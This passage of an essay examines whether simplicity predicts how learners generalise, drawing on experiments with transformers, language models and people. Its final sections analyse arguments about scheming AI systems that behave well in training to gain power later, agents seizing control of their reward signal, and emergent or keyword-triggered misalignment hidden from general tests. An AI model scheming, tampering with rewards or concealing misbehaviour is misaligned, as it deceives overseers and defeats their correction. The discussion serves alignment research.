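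This result fits a preference for simplicity, but it is weaker evidence than the tests on Markov chains. Nobody knows GPT-4's training mix well enough to derive the answer from it, and the researchers decided which rule counted as simple. Most measures would agree, since one rule uses one bit and the other uses three. But the simple rule always used the first bit, so a tendency to attend to the start of a string could produce the same result. A version of the test that copied a bit from a random position would separate the two explanations.

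### When a network stops favouring the simpler method

A network's preference can change during training, even if the data stay the same. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in three settings, one of which extends Laplace's urns. They filled a fixed number of urns with random proportions of coloured balls, then trained a transformer to predict the next colour in sequences of draws, each from a single urn.

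The network could predict the next colour in two ways. A memorising method stores the proportions in every training urn, works out which urn the draws probably came from, and predicts from that urn's proportions. A generalising method predicts only from the colours drawn so far, with a small correction like Laplace's. The memorising method predicts better on the training urns, but it is more complex because it stores them all.

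With few urns, the transformers soon behaved like the memorising method. With many urns they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and memorised later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain all this with one formula, in which N is the amount of training:

log-odds of memorising over generalising = γ × N^(1−α) × (memorising method's advantage in loss) − (difference in complexity penalty)

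The first term grows as training continues and the second does not, so the simpler method has the advantage early on and the better-fitting one overtakes it if training lasts long enough. More urns increase the penalty for memorising, so the overtaking happens later.

The researchers estimated the complexity of each method by compressing its code and data with several programs and taking the smallest size, which they raised to a power, β. They fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs at some combinations of training time and number of urns or other tasks, and tested the formula on the rest. Its predictions closely matched the networks' outputs in all three settings, and in linear regression they explained an average of 97% of the variation.

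The formula describes many training runs with only three fitted numbers, and it also led to predictions that the researchers then checked. One was that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than in proportion to the number of urns. It did, although the last two points departed from the predicted curve. But the researchers had to estimate β, which sets how much the network penalises complexity, from the network itself. β fell as they made the network's layers wider, so larger networks memorised more. A forecaster who knew only the compressed sizes would know which method was simpler, but not when a given network would stop using it.

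The methods could differ greatly after an unbroken run of one colour. If there are eight colours and 64 training urns, and someone draws 100 red balls in a row, the generalising method gives red a probability of 101/108, or about 94%, on the next draw. The memorising method assigns nearly all its probability to the reddest of its training urns. With proportions as random as in this experiment, that urn would typically be a little under half red, so the method would still give red a probability below 50% on the next draw.

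A network that had moved from generalising to memorising would therefore forecast the run worse after more training. This prediction is calculated from the two methods rather than observed in a network, since Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula only on sequences like those in training, where such a run would hardly ever occur.

### Asking for an explanation

The experiments described so far infer a network's hypothesis from its predictions. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, instead asked language models to state their hypotheses. Their questions describe a made-up world in which some categories belong to larger ones, as cats belong to mammals, but with invented names such as "dalpist" and "gergit". The model then reads some observations and has to explain them.

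In one example, David and Brian are sorples, sorples are dropants, and dropants are gompers. Angela is a gomper. David, Brian and Angela are all rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy. A model could also explain the observations with several narrower rules, or by repeating that each of the three is rainy.

Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and as strongly correct only if it exactly matched the simplest set of hypotheses. They also scored each answer by how many times its explanations used each hypothesis on average, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set has three hypotheses, which the explanations use nine times, an average of three. A rival set has five hypotheses, which the explanations use ten times, an average of two, so it scores two thirds.

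They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3, with 100 questions in each condition. When a question had one missing hypothesis and only one level of kinds, every model with reported results exceeded 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Questions with several missing hypotheses and more levels were much harder. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older open model, Llama3-70B, and often explained nearly all the observations when there were few levels. But even their strong accuracy was well below their weak accuracy and fell faster as levels were added.

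Common mistakes included reversing a rule, repeating an observation as its own explanation, and adding rules that a broader rule already covered. Eight worked examples of the same difficulty helped with the harder questions, but easier examples made little difference.

Anyone who used this measure to predict that a language model would state the simplest explanation would often have been wrong. The measure itself seems reasonable. Three people with graduate training each chose the best of three explanations for 100 questions, and the measure agreed with the majority 79% of the time. However, they were told to prefer concise explanations, while Sun and Saparov's sample prompt for the models asks only for hypotheses that explain all the observations. Some of the gap between the measure and the models' answers may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the task.

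A longer explanation can also make the same predictions as a shorter one. A model with the rules "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy" contains a useless rule, but it predicts the same weather for every gomper as a model with only the first rule. A model that only lists the three observations predicts nothing about the next gomper. This second mistake matters much more for forecasting, and a test of extrapolation would have to include new cases.

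### A run that breaks on a set date

None of these experiments gave a network a run that breaks on a set date, but if training mixes explain how networks extrapolate, we can predict what one would do. Suppose we train a transformer on many records like the ten runs from the section on changes of mind, where nine broke after day 30 and one never did. If it learns this mix well, it should be almost certain of a sunrise on each of the first 30 days, then put the chance of a break on day 31 at about 90%, even if "always" has a short program. If the sun rises anyway, that forecast will have been mistaken, and the transformer should become almost certain of "always".

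If the training mix instead contains equal numbers of unbroken and broken records, with the breaks following the thinning spread, the chance of a break after n ones should be about 1/(n+1)². This is the same as for the learner that treated "never breaks" and "breaks some day" as two theories. So the same network design could learn either prior, and the experimenter would know the right forecast before training began.

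The experimenter does not know an ordinary language model's training mix and would have to measure the model's bias from its outputs. One way is to give the model runs of many lengths and record the probability it assigns to a break after each. Under a universal prior on an ordinary machine, that probability should rise at lengths a short program can specify, such as 64 and 128. A model trained on human writing might instead assign higher probability to lists ending after 10 or 100 items.

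## Whether people extrapolate the simplest pattern

People tend to expect a run to break if they think a chance device produced it, and to continue if they think a skilled person did. Gamblers who have just seen several reds often bet on black, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy, which Laplace described in his essay on probabilities. Basketball fans, by contrast, tend to believe that a player who has scored several times in a row has a "hot hand" and is more likely to score again.

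### One wheel, two expectations

The same person can hold both expectations at once. Thirty-two students at City University in London played 200 rounds on a computerised roulette wheel that was half red and half blue. In each round they predicted the colour, rated their confidence, and won or lost five pence. Each outcome was independent of the others, and the two colours were equally likely.

The sequence of colours and the sequence of right and wrong predictions had identical statistics, yet the students expected runs of one colour to end and runs of correct predictions to continue. The longer a run of one colour had lasted, the less often they predicted that colour again. But the more predictions in a row they had got right, the more confident they were about the next one, at least for runs of up to four. Runs of wrong predictions made them less confident.

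Choosing a colour and rating one's confidence are different kinds of answer, so the experimenters ran another test that used only one kind. They showed 33 students in Israel strings of 21 symbols and asked whether each string came from an athlete or a chance device, such as a basketball player's shots or tosses of a coin. Every string had 11 of one symbol and 10 of the other, but the symbol changed from one position to the next between 20% and 80% of the time. The students tended to attribute strings with long runs to the athlete and strings with many changes to the chance device.

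Later work supports the importance of a sequence's source. In *Randomness and inductions from streaks*, Burns and Corpus (2004) found that people expected runs to continue in situations they judged non-random and to reverse in situations they judged random. In *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, Fischer and Savranevski (2015) asked people to describe what might have produced various strings. The answers fell into four categories, two of which were chance devices and human performance.

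Rao and Hastie (2020), in *Predicting outcomes in a sequence of binary events*, found the gambler's fallacy under narrower conditions. They ran six experiments with sequences of eight outcomes from a random device, a person pursuing a goal, or a financial market. People expected runs to reverse only when the source was a mechanical bingo cage with a known, fixed rate of 50%. This expectation was a mistake, because a run from such a cage gives no information about the next outcome. The fallacy was also more common when people had to name the next outcome than when they estimated its probability.

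A forecaster also has to decide which response to predict. In an experiment by the psychologist Pierre Perruchet, people heard a tone that was followed half the time by a puff of air to the eye. After a run of puffs, they said another puff was less likely, but they blinked more often at the tone.

### What a simplicity measure would have predicted

A measure of simplicity that depends only on the string gives the same forecast for a run of reds and a run of wins, so it must be wrong about one of them. The learner in the first section, which starts with 1% on "always" and 99% on a fair coin, would give red a probability of about 62% after five reds. No mixture of these two hypotheses can put red below 50%, so a learner that bets on blue must be considering another hypothesis.

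One possible reason to expect a reversal is that the source uses up its outcomes. If someone deals five red cards from a shuffled pack, only 21 of the remaining 47 are red, so the chance of another red falls to about 45%. Similarly, the next carriage of a passing train is more likely to be the last after a hundred carriages than after three. The learner with the even spread increasingly expected a break for the same reason. The psychologists who ran the roulette experiment suggest that people learn to expect reversals from natural events like these, and streaks from watching human performance. Other researchers have measured real streaks in golf putting, darts and bowling. Several earlier studies found that the bias disappeared in experiments of 1,000 trials or more, which is what we would expect if people can unlearn it.

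A defender of simplicity could include a description of the source in the data. The simplest hypothesis about a roulette wheel may then differ from the simplest one about an athlete. But the forecaster would need to know what the learner believes about wheels and athletes, and the forecast would depend mostly on those beliefs.

### Passing a pattern from person to person

People can continue a curve in more ways than they can continue a run of repeated observations. Researchers can measure which curves people favor using iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, models of this process show how learners' prior biases shape its outcome.

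Psychologists arranged 288 students in Louisiana into 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of various widths, learned what height of vertical bar went with each, and then answered 50 test questions without feedback. These answers became the next student's lessons. The first student in a chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Whatever the starting pattern, 28 of the 32 chains ended with a rising straight line. Three ended with a falling line and one did not settle.

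A mathematical result explains why such chains could reveal a prior. Suppose every learner gives "rising" a prior of 80% and "falling" 20%, and each lesson points to the teacher's hypothesis 90% of the time. Each learner applies Bayes' rule and adopts a hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its posterior. If the original lesson comes from a falling line, the chance of adopting "rising" is 37% for the first learner, 57% for the second and almost 80% for the ninth. As the chain gets longer, this chance approaches the 80% prior, whichever pattern the chain started with.

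This depends on how people choose a hypothesis. If each learner in the example adopted the more probable one, "rising" would settle at 50%, and the experimenter would infer the wrong prior. The students' chains therefore show that people favour rising lines, but the figure of 28 out of 32 does not directly measure how strongly.

A forecaster who counted parameters would have wrongly predicted a flat line, because a flat line needs one number while a rising or falling line needs two. Program length might predict the result better, because "copy the input" is a very short program for a rising line. But the students may also have known that larger amounts of one thing often go with larger amounts of another.

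### Choosing a curve

*The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) compared people's preferences with the Bayesian Occam factor. Participants saw five points and seven curves that fit them, ranging from smooth to wiggly, and the study collected 200 rankings across four sets of points. The curve that the Bayesian calculation favoured received the most first-place votes, at 37%. The curve that had actually generated the points and two smoother ones received between 15% and 18% each, and the three wiggliest received few. People penalised overly smooth curves less than the calculation did.

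People can also prefer curves that are too complex. Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014), in *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, showed 75 people scatterplots of two invented properties of minerals. Each plot came with four curves, from a straight line (degree 1) to a curve with up to three bends (degree 4). Two standard statistical criteria, which reward fit and penalise parameters, favoured degree 2 for half the plots and degree 3 for the rest. Unbiased choices would average degree 2.5, but people's choices averaged 2.72.

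The researchers then kept the curves and changed the points so that simpler curves fit slightly better. The average degree chosen fell to 2.12. This shows some preference for simplicity, but the straight line was now both the simplest option and the best fit, and the average was still above its degree of 1. Some of that gap may come from people spreading their answers over the options.

Another test suggested a further reason. People rated the straight lines as the worst fit on average, although these fit slightly better than the other curves. Johnson and colleagues propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) applies this account to explanations of events. If this account is right, a forecaster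 has to know which tendency will be stronger in a given task. The task seems to matter, because Little and Shiffrin (2009) found that people who drew their own curves made them too simple.

### Which kinds of complexity people penalise

In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly people prefer simplicity. On each trial, people saw ten dots and two shapes and had to say which shape contained the centre from which the dots had scattered. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds.

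Suppose one shape is a single point and the other is a line four units long. The dots scatter with a standard deviation of one unit in each direction, and their average position is equally far from the point and the middle of the line. A learner that considers only the nearest place on each shape prefers neither. With equal priors, the Bayesian Occam factor favours the point by about 5 to 1, because most places on the line are far from the dots.

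Doubling the line's length raises these odds to about 10 to 1. Moving the dots opposite one end of the original line has the same effect, because only half as much of the line is then close to them. A shape that curves away from the dots also has fewer places near them. Piasini and colleagues call these penalties dimensionality, volume, boundary and robustness.

They tested 202 people, with about 50 assigned to each penalty. They then tested 201 other people, who were asked instead which shape was closest to the middle of the dots. Complexity doesn't matter for that question. In the table, 0 means people ignored a feature and 1 means they gave it the ideal Bayesian weight relative to distance.

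| Penalty | What makes a shape more complex | Asked which shape produced the dots | Asked which shape was closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Being a line instead of a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Robustness | Curving away from the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Boundary | Having its nearest place at an end | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | Being longer | 0.23 | 0.19 |

People penalised all four kinds of complexity, but only the weight they gave to boundary was close to ideal. They also kept penalising complexity when the question gave them no reason to, whereas neural networks trained on that question almost entirely stopped. Simulated visual noise shifted choices towards the more complex shape, so difficulty in seeing the dots precisely does not explain people's preference for the simpler one.

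In the reviews published with *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, one reviewer noted that the experiment used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that two of the penalties varied from trial to trial, but agreed that a broader range of shapes would be worth testing. Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the spot. The researchers had suggested that people give volume little weight because it is hard to compute, but they conceded in their reply that volume in this task depends only on the length of a line, which makes that explanation less convincing.

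### Choosing the measure afterwards

A critic can object that psychologists have so many measures of simplicity that one will always match what people did. Tania Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) measured simplicity by counting the causes in an explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* considers counting only the unexplained causes. If a virus causes a fever and the fever causes thirst, the virus and the fever are both causes, but only the virus is unexplained. Other researchers count parameters or measure description length.

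*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that a pattern's formal complexity is generally a poor guide to how easily people learn it, and that this complexity depends on which mental operations one assumes to be basic. For example, people notice symmetry in a figure more easily than they notice two identical copies side by side, although mirroring takes an extra operation. A psychologist could make symmetry the simpler pattern by treating mirroring as basic, but would then be choosing the measure to fit the result.

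His other examples are harder to accommodate. Adults learn a pattern of repeated sounds when vowels carry it, but not when consonants do. Any measure that depends only on the pattern will assign both cases the same complexity, just as it will for runs of reds and runs of wins.

Some researchers chose their measure of simplicity in advance rather than fitting it to people's answers. Piasini and colleagues registered their plan before collecting the data, and most of their formula dates from 1997. Lombrozo used the same measure, the number of causes, in all four of her experiments. According to Johnson and colleagues, 80% of her participants preferred the simpler explanation when it was as probable as the complex one, and 40% still did when it was one-tenth as probable. Johnson and colleagues used criteria that statisticians had developed for other purposes. People's answers departed from those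 criteria, which could not have happened if the researchers had fitted the criteria to the answers.

This reply answers the charge that simplicity can explain anything, but it supports only modest forecasts. Piasini and colleagues fixed the formula but estimated the weight on each penalty from people's choices. When the question changed, the four weights kept the same order, but the weight on dimensionality fell by half. The choice of building blocks can also be decisive. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) describes an experiment by Schulz in which people favoured curve continuations built from a small set of basic parts, which someone had to choose before the experiment could begin.

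### Separating simplicity from experience

An experimenter could separate a simplicity bias from knowledge of how sources behave by controlling what people have seen a source do. For example, people could watch an unfamiliar machine produce many records that all begin the same way, some continuing with a simple pattern and the others with a complex one. The machine would then start a new record, and people would estimate the probability of each continuation.

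If both patterns have been equally common, someone who relies only on the machine's history will give each a probability of 50%, while someone with a simplicity bias will give the simple pattern a higher probability. The experimenter can vary the mix between groups to find the one at which people consider the two patterns equally likely. If the complex pattern makes up 80% of the records in that mix, the bias favors the simple pattern by odds of 4 to 1, or 2 bits.

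Within each group, half the people should be told that the machine works by chance and half that a skilled person controls it. A bias towards simplicity should favour the same pattern by about the same amount under both descriptions. If the preference changes with the description, beliefs about the source explain at least the difference. The experimenter should also include patterns that different measures of simplicity rank in opposite orders, such as Endress's mirrored and copied shapes, and publish each measure's predictions beforehand.

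The length of training also matters, because people's expectations can change within a single session. Wilson and colleagues showed ten people a series of curves with an underlying linear trend, and after only a few examples the participants seemed increasingly to expect such trends. If a preference for simplicity came from a prior, it should weaken as people see more of the machine's records, so the experimenter would need to measure it after both short and long training.

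## Whether simplicity can predict what an AI system will pursue

An AI system that behaves well throughout its training may be aiming at what its developers asked for, or it may have some other goal and behave well because its developers would otherwise change it. Both possibilities imply the same behaviour during training, just as "always" and "until day X" imply the same sunrises up to day X. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the goals that are consistent with the training rewards the training-compatible goal set, and assume that the system learns one of them. Some writers appeal to simplicity to predict which one.

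Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines this appeal in section 4.3 of *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, in his sense, is a system that does well in training as a way of gaining power later. The argument for expecting schemers goes as follows:

1. Training favours simple algorithms.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme.
3. A system that does not scheme needs a more specific goal to earn high reward.
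4. Training can therefore find a simpler goal among the schemers than among the other systems, so it will tend to produce a schemer.

A related argument, which does not rely on simplicity, is that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the systems that earn high reward. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version, which is that a system could become a schemer in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it.

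### What "simple" could mean here

Evan Hubinger, whose version of the simplicity argument Carlsmith discusses, measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that a network's weights implement. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the programming language in the same way. Carlsmith is not sure that the constant in the invariance theorem is harmless, and the example of machine V shows that the constant can reverse a forecast.

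He prefers to count the parameters (weights) that the network uses to encode the algorithm. This needs no outside language, and parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He leaves open exactly how to count them.

People also call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it was probable to begin with. Suppose one resident of a town is a murderer, and half the residents are men. "The murderer is a man" then has a prior of 50%, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. In this sense, the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition and doesn't predict which goals a system will pursue.

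Carlsmith does not want to assume, as some discussions do, that all the measures track one objective simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that two of them are connected in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. If the weights have a fixed precision, the smallest overall size of the weights that can compute a function tracks the function's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic factor. The result holds in the limit of large complexities, so the two measures can still rank a pair of short goals differently.

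### From simple algorithms to simple goals

For the first step, Carlsmith finds it most convincing that an algorithm using fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that earns reward. He also mentions Mingard's evidence that random weights tend to produce simple functions, but says he has not investigated it in depth.

Neither consideration is specifically about goals. A network that favours simple patterns may predict well because many patterns in the world are simple, but the world contains no true goal that this bias could help it find. Carlsmith compares a training process that also favoured simple goals to a person who thinks no morality is objectively true but still prefers a simple one because simple theories tend to be right in other fields.

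Hubinger adds up the complexity of a system's model of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other systems. Carlsmith doubts this, since a schemer also has to work out when to behave well, which may take extra parameters. How much simpler a schemer's goal can be also depends on what the developers asked for. "Act in accordance with human values" is presumably complex, but "get gold coins on the episode" (one round of training) is not. Hubinger and his co-authors have suggested that "minimize next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

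### A millionth of a network, or a quadrillion to one

In one of two rough estimates of how much a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith supposes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal left out honesty and took only one parameter would save almost a million parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

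But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to know what its trainers reward. A simpler goal therefore saves only some of the parameters used to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. This step is like pointing to an entry in a database of concepts. If the database holds 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label is enough for each, so at one parameter per bit a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

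Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how simplicity affects a goal's probability. If a simple goal helps only by freeing parameters, 50 of them will hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a goal's prior, as in Solomonoff's theory, 50 bits favour the simpler goal by about a quadrillion to 1. Even a small difference in labels would then matter. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, the developers' goal is at location 12,634, which takes 14 bits to write, and a goal that leads to scheming is somewhere in the first 100, which takes at most 7. Under the halving rule, that difference favours the scheming goal by at least 128 to 1. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects systems in proportion to their simplicity. That is reasonable, but his conclusion that the advantage is small depends on that choice.

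### Gold coins and hydrogen

If training selects strongly for simple goals, and the route it takes through possible networks does not matter, it should produce a system with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal. A system trained only to collect gold coins would then pursue hydrogen, although hydrogen never came up in training.

Carlsmith is sceptical of using simplicity to predict what an AI system will pursue, and the best-known comparison, human evolution, counts against such predictions. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and human goals are fairly clearly related to fitness. People do not pursue whatever can be described most briefly in terms of physics. Carlsmith adds that the outcome of evolution plausibly depends on the path it takes, so it is not a clean test of an argument that ignores paths.

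A defender could say that goals that come up often in training are simpler for the network to adopt. This would remove the hydrogen prediction, but it would also support the rival hypotheses, because what the developers asked for and the reward itself come up more often than almost anything else.

The ranking of the same two goals can reverse when the measure changes. Suppose a network collects coins either because its goal is "get gold coins on the episode" or because its goal is "maximize hydrogen" and collecting coins prevents retraining. The figures below are made up for illustration.

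| Measure | Gold coins | Hydrogen | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the goal in code | 60 bits | 20 bits | Hydrogen |
| Parameters used to pursue it | 20 | 210 | Gold coins |
| Steps to choose an action | 100 | 150 | Gold coins |

The code is in a language with chemistry built in, where hydrogen is the first element, while specifying the gold coin goal requires an element, a shape and a rule for when the episode ends. As in Hubinger's analysis, only the goal differs. In the second row, the network already has both concepts, so pointing to either takes few parameters, but the hydrogen goal requires 200 more for the reasoning that leads from hydrogen to coins. That reasoning also takes time, which Carlsmith treats as the main argument against expecting schemers, since they have to reason backwards from their long-term goals to the need to do well in training.

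If we combine the measures, the result depends on how much weight running time gets. Under the milder speed prior, taking 1.5 times as long adds a penalty of about 0.6 bits, so hydrogen keeps nearly all of its 40-bit lead. Running time would reverse the ranking only if it had much more weight or a hard limit. Networks do have such a limit, because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but whether scheming would exceed it depends on the particular network.

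Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, other things equal, but the difference may be quite small once a system understands the world well. He is also suspicious of the theory behind the argument, including the notion of simplicity and the claim that training selects for simplicity.

### The objection from networks that learn to add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), and put the chance of spontaneous scheming in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They begin with a parody of the counting argument. Far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail on new cases than succeed, so training should almost always produce a network that fails.

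One network was trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that use two numbers of up to four digits. It learned to solve new problems, even though there are 19,999 possible sums and practically every function that fits the 992 problems gets nearly all the others wrong. Networks can also represent functions that fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others.

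Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as they did for the two sunrise learners who grouped the possible breaks differently.

They also object that "simple" is ambiguous. It may just mean "likely", as in Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. If it refers to the measured biases of networks, they think the evidence points away from scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming. In a second parody, simplicity should favour overfitting, because a network that overfits could use a very simple function, such as a constant, outside the training examples.

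Carlsmith replied in a long comment under the essay. He thinks that fitting the training examples and then switching to a constant is far from simple, and the addition example supports this. Specifying a typical set of 992 problems out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. A program that adds only on those problems and answers 0 to all others must contain this information, which a program that always adds doesn't need. However, a schemer doesn't need such a list either. Its behaviour changes under a condition like "nobody could stop me now", which may be short to state for a system that understands its situation. The failure of the parody therefore doesn't change the strength of the simplicity argument about schemers.

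To defend the hazy counting argument, Carlsmith imagines that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give substantial probability to his having eaten at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, tells us little about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if the same bias prevents both. Carlsmith notes that an obvious candidate for that bias is simplicity, which may favour schemers.

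The reply works against the claim that overfitting settles the matter, but the restaurant example has an advantage over the original argument because restaurants, unlike possible goals, are natural things to count. Carlsmith admits that his argument is not rigorous and says that direct evidence about training's biases could quickly outweigh it.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal as a separate part. They think it learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that people may describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal. If so, the length of a goal is the length of an observer's description, which need not correspond to anything training selects. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals explain some human behaviour. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and represents the flight as a way of getting there. Present systems may fit either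 account to different degrees, so anyone who uses simplicity to predict a system's goals also has to define what counts as having one.

### Two readings of a reward

A system that learns its goal from rewards faces a further ambiguity. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Suppose a supervisor checks whether a room is clean and types a reward into the agent's computer. The reward may depend on the state of the room or on the number that the computer receives. As long as nobody interferes with the computer, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so observing those rewards doesn't change the odds between them.

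The two hypotheses imply different actions once the agent can interfere with its rewards. If the number is what matters, the agent has a reason to take over the computer and enter high rewards itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this hypothesis, because everything the agent learns about its goal reaches it as a signal, and no signal can show that the goal is something other than the signal itself.

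The paper reaches this result "given a few assumptions", as its abstract puts it. For ambiguity to lead to interference, the learner's bias must not favour the room hypothesis so heavily that the agent ignores the signal hypothesis. The signal hypothesis need not be the simpler one, but it must keep enough probability to be worth acting on or testing.

Simplicity could supply that probability, but the result again depends on how simplicity is measured. In a language built from physics, a number in a memory chip may be easier to specify than a clean room. In a language model trained on human writing, the clean room may be easier to specify, because "clean room" is a familiar phrase, unlike the location of the chip.

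*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses program length to make a related argument about a common safeguard. Developers often train a system to imitate people, then penalise it for departing from the imitation while it learns to earn reward. A policy that earns nearly the maximum reward has a short description, so an imitator that weights hypotheses by program length should give some probability to a person acting this way in unfamiliar situations. The reward-seeking system can then act this way without a large penalty. Whether this applies to real networks depends on how closely they approximate a bias towards short programs. The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever has argued that they do in some sense, and that this is why they generalise well.

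### Why narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, lets researchers see which of two generalisations a network learns. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

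The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "do harm when writing code", and a broad one, "do harm". The broad rule is shorter because it has no condition. But the models behave well before fine-tuning, so the narrow rule changes fewer of their answers. Someone who measured simplicity by how little a rule changes the models' behaviour would have predicted harm only in code.

The broad rule also seems to be easier for the network to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the broad solution much easier to achieve than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises the same work as showing that the broad solution is easier for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This kind of ease is closer to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity than to code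 length, because it concerns how hard it is to make a change in a particular network.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved alternative by fine-tuning one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. Among runs that fitted the advice equally well, none gave clearly less harmful answers to other questions. This would be expected if the narrow solution were hard to reach, though they point out that all their runs may have reached the same solution. They also found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well-behaved its later answers were.

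*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation for this. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal activity contains a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated subjects, that corresponds to a harmful character. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, which also fits a preference for short rules, since a narrow rule would have to list more subjects.

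This account need not conflict with the finding about ease. A network that already represents a harmful character can adopt it with a small change, so the starting model serves as the reference machine. A forecaster has to study that model to judge how simple a rule is for it, because the rule's wording doesn't show this.

One of Betley and colleagues' controls supports the same point. When they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A measure that looked only at the code would have given the same forecast with or without that context.

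Data can also exclude the broad rule. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models misbehaved only when certain keywords or contexts were present. Mixing in other data, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the harmful examples. Good behaviour on ordinary prompts contradicts "always do harm" but not "do harm in this context". The result also weakens Belrose and Pope's point about sudden changes, because these networks did learn to change their behaviour on a cue, but it does not show that networks would learn to do so without data that required it.

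Other results complicate the evidence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but largely because their responses differed in length. When lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Training on harmless data can also have broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions that training on an outdated classification of birds can shift a model's apparent identity. It also notes that Minder and colleagues consider narrow data an unrealistic stand-in for full training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for these broad effects as still contested. None of these experiments tested whether a model had acquired a long-term goal and was hiding it.

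### What a forecast has to fix

As in the tests on people, a forecaster has to choose the measure of simplicity before seeing the result. For fine-tuning, the forecaster also has to write down both candidate rules, choose the starting model in which to measure their simplicity, and say how much broad behaviour a given difference in simplicity should produce. The amount of training matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the model fitted the narrow data better.

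The scoring of misalignment also needs fixing. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a common measure of emergent misalignment gives substantially different results for identical outputs when the judge or threshold changes, and it does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports capability, coherence and refusals separately.

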